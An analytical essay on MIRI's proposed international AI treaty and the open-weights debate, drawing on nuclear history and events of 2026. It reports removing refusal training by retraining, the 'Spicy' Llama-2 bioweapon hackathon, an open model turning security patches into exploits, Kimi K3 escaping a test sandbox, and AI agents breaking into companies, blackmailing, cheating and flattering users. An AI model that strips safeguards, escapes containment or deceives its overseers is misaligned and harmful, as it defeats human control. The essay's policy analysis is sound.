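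By a rough calculation, an AI treaty would have to work much better than the NPT has. Three countries tested their first nuclear device after the NPT took effect in 1970: India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Over 56 years, that is a rate of about 5.4% a year. If countries broke out of an AI halt at the same rate, the chance of going 30 years without a breakout would be 0.946³⁰, or about 19%. To raise that chance to 90%, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.35%, roughly one-fifteenth of the NPT-era rate.

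The NPT's rate may not apply to AI. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a superintelligence in secret, and a country that tried might fail. MIRI's draft is also stricter than the NPT, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips and members could use force against anyone who broke the ban. Scher and colleagues mention further safeguards they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences.

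MIRI's draft agreement increases the risk by keeping existing chips and factories so that people can go on using AI. If governments destroyed them, a country that wanted to cheat might need ten years or more to rebuild. Keeping them gives other countries much less time to react, so the agreement depends on rapid detection and a credible threat of force. The NPT's history is not encouraging on either. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

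### What the Baruch Plan can teach

In 1946, before the NPT, the United States proposed the more ambitious Baruch Plan. Countries would have handed atomic energy to an international body with control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which examine why this plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the emerging Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance.

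MIRI's draft partly avoids that mistake, because the United States would give up its lead in AI and China would get an equal veto. Other countries have more reason to complain, because two powers would control an agreement that binds everyone. Hatz notes that critics have long made a similar complaint about the nuclear regime, and that AI proposals built around a club of advanced states could deepen the same divide.

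Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. They think a similar deal on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. In place of mutual vulnerability, MIRI relies on the belief that a superintelligence would kill whoever built it. Leaders who don't believe this will see the treaty much as Stalin's government saw the Baruch Plan.

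Hatz argues that such comparisons are useful even though the technologies differ. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, that is worth knowing. Other lessons don't depend on physics. In one of the reviewed works, Ord describes how Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concludes that an AI project shouldn't leave safety work until the last moment and count on a secret lead to give it time. This weakens the case for a national race to superintelligence, the main rival to MIRI's plan. Opinion can also move quickly, as it did between 1944 and 1951, when serious people considered proposals that would normally have looked naive.

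### Does superintelligence create a lethal threshold?

Even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while a slightly better AI system gives only a slight advantage, as a slightly better engine would. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

MIRI's answer depends entirely on a more extreme form of that exception. If AI above some level of ability is lethal to everyone, a treaty has to prevent every violation, so a very strict one makes sense. If there is no such level, a country that trained an oversized model would gain only a modest advantage, others could catch up, and bombing its datacentres would be hard to justify.

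Kraus, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the website Lawfare, doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares have established the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Kraus also argues that a hostile AI might lose, because companies could use cheap models to watch it for signs of scheming and billions of other capable AI agents might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side either.

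The book's fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers hardly test it and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found this implausible. By September 2026, the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI incidents. Neither had capped AI training, but both were more alert to AI's risks than the governments in the story.

A harsher criticism comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI and therefore has a commercial interest in the dispute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of evidence (this is Matthew Barnett, not MIRI's Peter Barnett). Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI systems blackmailing people, cheating and flattering users as signs of "alien" drives. Barnett and colleagues call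 these familiar human failings. They also point out that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while AI training adjusts every weight directly. They therefore expect a much closer match between what engineers train for and what they get.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that engineers will get only one try. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. During that stage, people can notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a test is safe only if the system is too weak to kill everyone when it fails, so safe tests can't show how a stronger system will behave. They compare this to using tests on Earth to judge whether a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares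 never explain why the break between the weaker and stronger systems should be so sharp.

On the EA Forum, a commenter defending the book argued that some dangers, such as a model that deceives its trainers, may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case a lack of evidence now would prove little. Another commenter thought the dispute over "alien" drives missed the point, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims could be just as dangerous.

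The OpenAI agents that were breaking into other companies by July 2026 fit the middle stage that Barnett and colleagues describe, because they caused trouble that people survived and could study. But fixing such agents doesn't prove that the same methods would work on a system able to defeat any attempt to fix it. That is a reason for caution, but it is far from enough to justify the 99.5% chance of dying from AI that Yudkowsky once gave a New York Times columnist, because a theory with few testable predictions about today's systems can't support that much confidence.

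### Would the treaty still be enough?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that it had to come before AI could automate much of AI research. After that, even running an existing model would be dangerous, because the model could find better training methods that make up for the limits on chips. Governments would have to control what models do as well as how people train them, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible. Scher and colleagues cited forecasts that AI would automate AI research between 2028 and 2033.

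By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of their research, but it was still much weaker at coming up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't been exposed to. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

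AI has also made some progress on safety research, which Kraus considers perhaps the best reason for optimism. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, using methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Those failures were easy to measure, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell whether a proposed method for controlling a superintelligence was right.

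Better training methods have probably made the draft treaty's limits less effective since 2025, though its director-general could lower them to compensate. The draft also lacks detailed rules for what existing models may do, which is a bigger gap. It would probably need such rules before it could do what its authors promised in 2025.

### The path to a treaty and the politics of 2026

MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route, which they call hypothetical and not a recommendation. The table compares its first four stages with public events up to December 2026.

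| Stage | Main steps | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations | Leaders rule out some uses of AI, such as striking first with AI cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals; both countries track chips | An understanding on military AI, with no agreed text |
| 2. Regular contact | Secure channels, yearly confidential reports on powerful systems, advance notice of large training runs | An agreed channel for AI incidents |
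| 3. Negotiation | Talks on training limits, trials of ways to check how chips are used | None announced |
| 4. Treaty | The full agreement takes effect | None |

In the last two stages, countries would use the halt to solve the safety problems and then build superintelligence cautiously.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he called for AI to stay under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs. Washington also announced a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, so the term in official American documents now covers ordinary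 chatbots as well as the systems MIRI wants to ban.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same disagreement, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

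So far, the two governments have come closer to Klyman and Piliero's advice than to MIRI's. These critics argue that countries can't stop each other from having AI, so they should agree on how to use it. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous naval manoeuvres but not the ships. They suggested a similar system of warnings about AI incidents and large training runs. Such measures could grow into MIRI's second stage, but could also become a permanent alternative to a ban.

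Support for slowing down has grown inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is closer to MIRI's Off Switch than to its Halt, because the signatories asked for the means to slow AI down, not for an immediate stop. The campaigner Andrea Miotti went further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), calling for a ban on superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

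Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposed wait is far shorter than a halt of several decades. But a government with inspectors inside the labs and the power to block a training run would have part of what it needs to enforce a longer stop. For MIRI's treaty to work, China would have to build the same capacity and let Americans check it.

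## Do open weights speed up dangerous capabilities or help safety research?

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and retrain it, and the company can't take the weights back. Inspectors who can count chips have no way to count these copies. Chinese companies now publish the best open models. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore have to deal with copies that neither government controls.

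Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum often merge three claims about open weights: that they help criminals, that they speed up AI progress in general, and that they help outside researchers make AI safer. All three could be true at once. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, argued in 2025 that some open models would cause many deaths but probably still do more good than harm.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

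A company that keeps its weights private can watch what users ask, block dangerous requests and close accounts. None of this works on a model that runs on somebody else's computer. The company can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but the EA Forum explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes how this leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Developers teach refusal by training the model on many examples of such requests being refused, and anyone who has the weights can reverse that by training it on examples where the model complies.

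Most criminals wouldn't have to do the retraining themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of versions without safeguards are already on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in 2025, it retrained a copy for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

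In the best-known experiment on this question, from 2023, Gopal and colleagues cheaply removed the safeguards from Meta's open model Llama-2-70B and called the result "Spicy". They then gave hackathon participants one hour to find out how to obtain and release a pandemic virus. The participants typed openly malicious requests into both versions. The ordinary model usually refused, while Spicy gave some participants nearly all the key information.

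Kaufman (2023), a colleague of some of the researchers, argued in *Public Weights?* that the study mixed up two questions. It showed that people can easily strip the safeguards from an open model. It couldn't show that the model made an attack easier, because no group tried the same task without AI. Kaufman guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse, but traders on a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%. An EA Forum critic added that the model often invented facts, and that when participants got stuck, the researchers questioned the model themselves, already knowing what to ask. One of the researchers replied that they were mainly worried about future models.

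The critics were right that the hackathon proved little about Llama-2's usefulness to a terrorist. By 2026 there was better evidence that open models could be dangerous in hacking. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but did not refuse to help with it, so nobody had to remove any safeguards. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that another open model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

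### Does publishing weights speed up AI progress?

In 2024 a LessWrong user asked whether releasing weights hastens artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. The user argued that Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok had revealed no interesting new training methods, so rivals learned little from them. Another person agreed but was more worried that companies in the habit of publishing everything might find it hard to stop once their models are dangerous, and said they should announce in advance when they will stop.

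Another commenter disagreed and pointed to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. It was never the best of its kind, but hobbyists used it to develop ways to control a picture's composition and to merge several models into one. The original poster doubted that merging had achieved much, and thought people would have built useful AI agents anyway by paying for access to closed models. Someone else said that release would matter a great deal if existing models only need better surrounding software to become AGI, because open weights let far more people look for that software.

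The poster also gave a reason to expect safety research to gain more than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers mostly study how to train a model, while much safety research examines finished models, which are what companies release. This is a good argument as long as the release doesn't also reveal a new training method. People who download a model can use it, but they would need enormous computing power to build its successor. Early critics of openness had expected anyone with a leaked algorithm to become a leading lab, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026).

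Open weights might even slow progress. Greenblatt speculated that they could cut the leading companies' revenue and therefore their investment. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes how cheap open models might do this by turning AI into a commodity and reducing the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the article also says that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips, so some of the lost money may pay for AI development elsewhere. Nobody has measured whether the net effect is to slow progress or speed it up.

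### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt estimated that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which all such models stay closed and have good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He put the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

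If the annual chance of a pandemic rises by exactly 0.1 percentage points and the average pandemic kills 30 million people, the expected toll is 30,000 deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million), less than a third of Greenblatt's total of 100,000. To reach his total, the chance would have to rise by 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. The larger figure is possible, because Greenblatt says the worst pandemics account for much of the risk, and a commenter thought 0.1% was too low. But it relies on a guess about how many competent people want to kill at random, and Greenblatt calls it very uncertain.

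Greenblatt thinks these deaths would make open release a bad idea if it had no effect on larger risks. At $1 million to $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Open release would offset that only if it raised world output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with selling access to the same model, and he doubts it would.

Greenblatt thinks open weights probably reduce the risk of an AI takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths from releasing them, because they help outside researchers and show the public what AI can do. Researchers can retrain an open model however they like, study a version without safeguards and look at its internal workings, which closed companies rarely allow. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

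Release would make up for a year's 100,000 extra pandemic deaths even if it reduced expected deaths from AI only slightly. If AI is expected to kill 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion of 8 billion people, the reduction needed is one part in 16,000, from 20% to 19.99875%. The reduction needed is still small, at one part in 800, for somebody who expects AI to kill 1% of humanity.

By the same arithmetic, if open weights raised takeover risk by one part in 16,000, for example by helping outsiders improve AI's general abilities, they would double the expected deaths to 200,000. No experiment could detect a change that small. The calculation therefore can't settle the question for anyone who isn't already confident that open weights reduce takeover risk. Greenblatt believes they do but doesn't fully defend that claim.

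His practical advice is more cautious than the calculation. He wouldn't campaign for release, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he would regard a company that released its weights as acting aggressively on its own authority. But he thinks people who mainly fear a takeover shouldn't campaign against release either, because release probably helps their cause and has powerful supporters. He adds that the benefit would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. That would allow much of the same research without the deaths, so it looks like the better policy where companies will agree to it.

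### Which models do safety researchers use?

One LessWrong commenter replied to Greenblatt that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with small ones of 8 to 32 billion weights. If so, companies could publish small models and keep the largest ones closed without hurting research much. Small models also become dangerous later than large ones, and developers can remove biology from their training data without losing many customers. Someone replied that researchers did use a 70-billion-weight Llama and would use larger models as the tools improved.

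Recent research mostly fits the objection. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which tested a way of making open models safer, used models with 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on automated safety researchers that also worked on small models. A few papers can't show what the whole field does, and some work, such as the government tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills, does need the largest models.

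Greenblatt's other benefit, public awareness, depends more on large models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley because it performed nearly as well as American models, and that its release set off a campaign in defence of open weights. But the debate that followed was largely about China and competition, so it is weak evidence that open releases make people worry about an AI takeover.

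### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by choosing a test score and counting the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

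Open models lag further behind closed ones in some skills. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 hacks about as well as the best closed models did half a year earlier. A LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because companies may have trained their models on the public questions. But testers often run open models through outside services that sometimes make them perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap.

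Greenblatt named two abilities that would probably make him oppose releasing a model's weights. One is speeding up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times, so that a year's improvement in training methods takes eight months. The other is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human help. He was unsure whether campaigning against such releases would be worthwhile, since he expected companies and governments to stop them anyway.

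There is no good public evidence that an open model has reached either point. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a tiny model built like itself, but that is a single piece of engineering. Epoch AI's October test, in which closed models did poorly at inventing a training method, suggests that open models, which lag behind them, are not yet strong researchers. The test doesn't rule out a 1.5-fold speedup, since AI could speed up research that much by saving time on coding alone.

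As for self-replication, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how the model escaped a closed test environment through a configuration mistake and reached the internet. It did no direct harm. To replicate, it would also have had to find enough computers, copy itself onto them and avoid being shut down. If closed models learn to do all that, the measured gaps between open and closed models suggest that open ones will follow within three to ten months.

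### Removing knowledge before release

Since people can train refusals away, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data, which added less than 1% to the computation. The resulting models did little better than guessing on questions about the subject, and their general abilities didn't suffer. After further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, they still knew much less about it than models trained without a filter.

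This protects a model much better than refusal training, but a user can get around it by giving the model the missing documents to read. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. The experiments used small models, and nobody knows how well the method works on models hundreds of times larger, which might infer some of the missing knowledge.

Moonshot did something similar with hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company took cyberattack material out of the training data before publishing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training.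 Moonshot probably couldn't remove what the base had already learned, and hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which the company wanted to improve. Still, a leading Chinese developer gave up some performance for safety, which is a welcome precedent.

### The industry letter and the case for waiting

Companies that supported open weights after Kimi K3's release signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories, Google and OpenAI joined within days, and by 2 August there were 235. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. It argues that closed models can also fail or be hacked, that open ones let many people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face had recently turned to open models because closed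 ones refused to help it analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic, which sells only closed models, didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. He pointed out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also doubts that wide access always favours defenders, because a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both sides have money at stake, but Amodei's biological example is a serious problem for the letter, which discusses defence almost entirely in terms of cybersecurity.

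MIRI is more pessimistic than Amodei. It expects companies to keep releasing highly capable open models if governments do nothing, and thinks this would "drastically increase" the danger from malicious actors. Yudkowsky's proposed ban covers large training runs whether or not the developer plans to release the weights, so it would stop both open and closed new models.

Alexander shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence but stays neutral on open weights. He thinks a takeover is more likely to start with the closed models, which are about six months ahead. If their makers solve the safety problem, they will have those six months to prepare for dangerous open models, and if they don't, banning open models won't save anybody.

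On crime, Alexander argues that governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one. He concludes that campaigners should use their influence only on dangers that come without warning, such as a superintelligence that hides its intentions until it can win. He says hackers will give plenty of warning. He expects bioterrorists to do so too, because most are incompetent, and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. In his view, one AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to make governments ban open weights.

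Alexander admits that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack in between. How likely this is depends on how often people try. Suppose the dangerous interval lasts a year. If somebody attempts an AI-assisted attack once every five years on average, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − *e*^(−0.2), or about 18%. With two attempts a year, it is 86%. Alexander expects AI to encourage more attempts, which would support his argument by making a warning more likely.

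A ban after the first attack would also come too late to contain the model the attacker used. It could stop the next release, but people would keep their copies and could go on retraining them. Waiting to ban releases until after an attack is therefore safer for hacking, where companies can repair most of the damage and fix the flaws, than for pandemics.

### What would the treaty do about weights already released?

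MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using downloaded models and would restrict only how much they could modify them. Scher and colleagues count any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which the treaty would limit to 10²³ FLOP. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the kind of upgrade they mean, and the treaty would have forbidden it if Moonshot's further training exceeded that limit.

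The limit wouldn't stop anyone from removing safeguards. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so retraining a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than 1/2,000 of the level at which the treaty requires approval, and 16 H100 chips running at full capacity could finish it in under five minutes.

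The chip rules would make the largest open models harder to run. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them, just over the 16 that anyone could keep without inspection. But the treaty's limit is based on chips' speed, not their memory. A dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, could legally hold the whole model, and smaller open models need far less memory.

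These gaps become serious once a finished model is dangerous just to run. Governments could order a company to switch off a closed model, but they would have to find every copy of an open one, including those on small clusters that the treaty leaves alone. Each new open release therefore raises the capability of the AI that would remain in private hands after a halt, and a treaty signed in 2027 would leave people with much more capable models than one signed in 2025.
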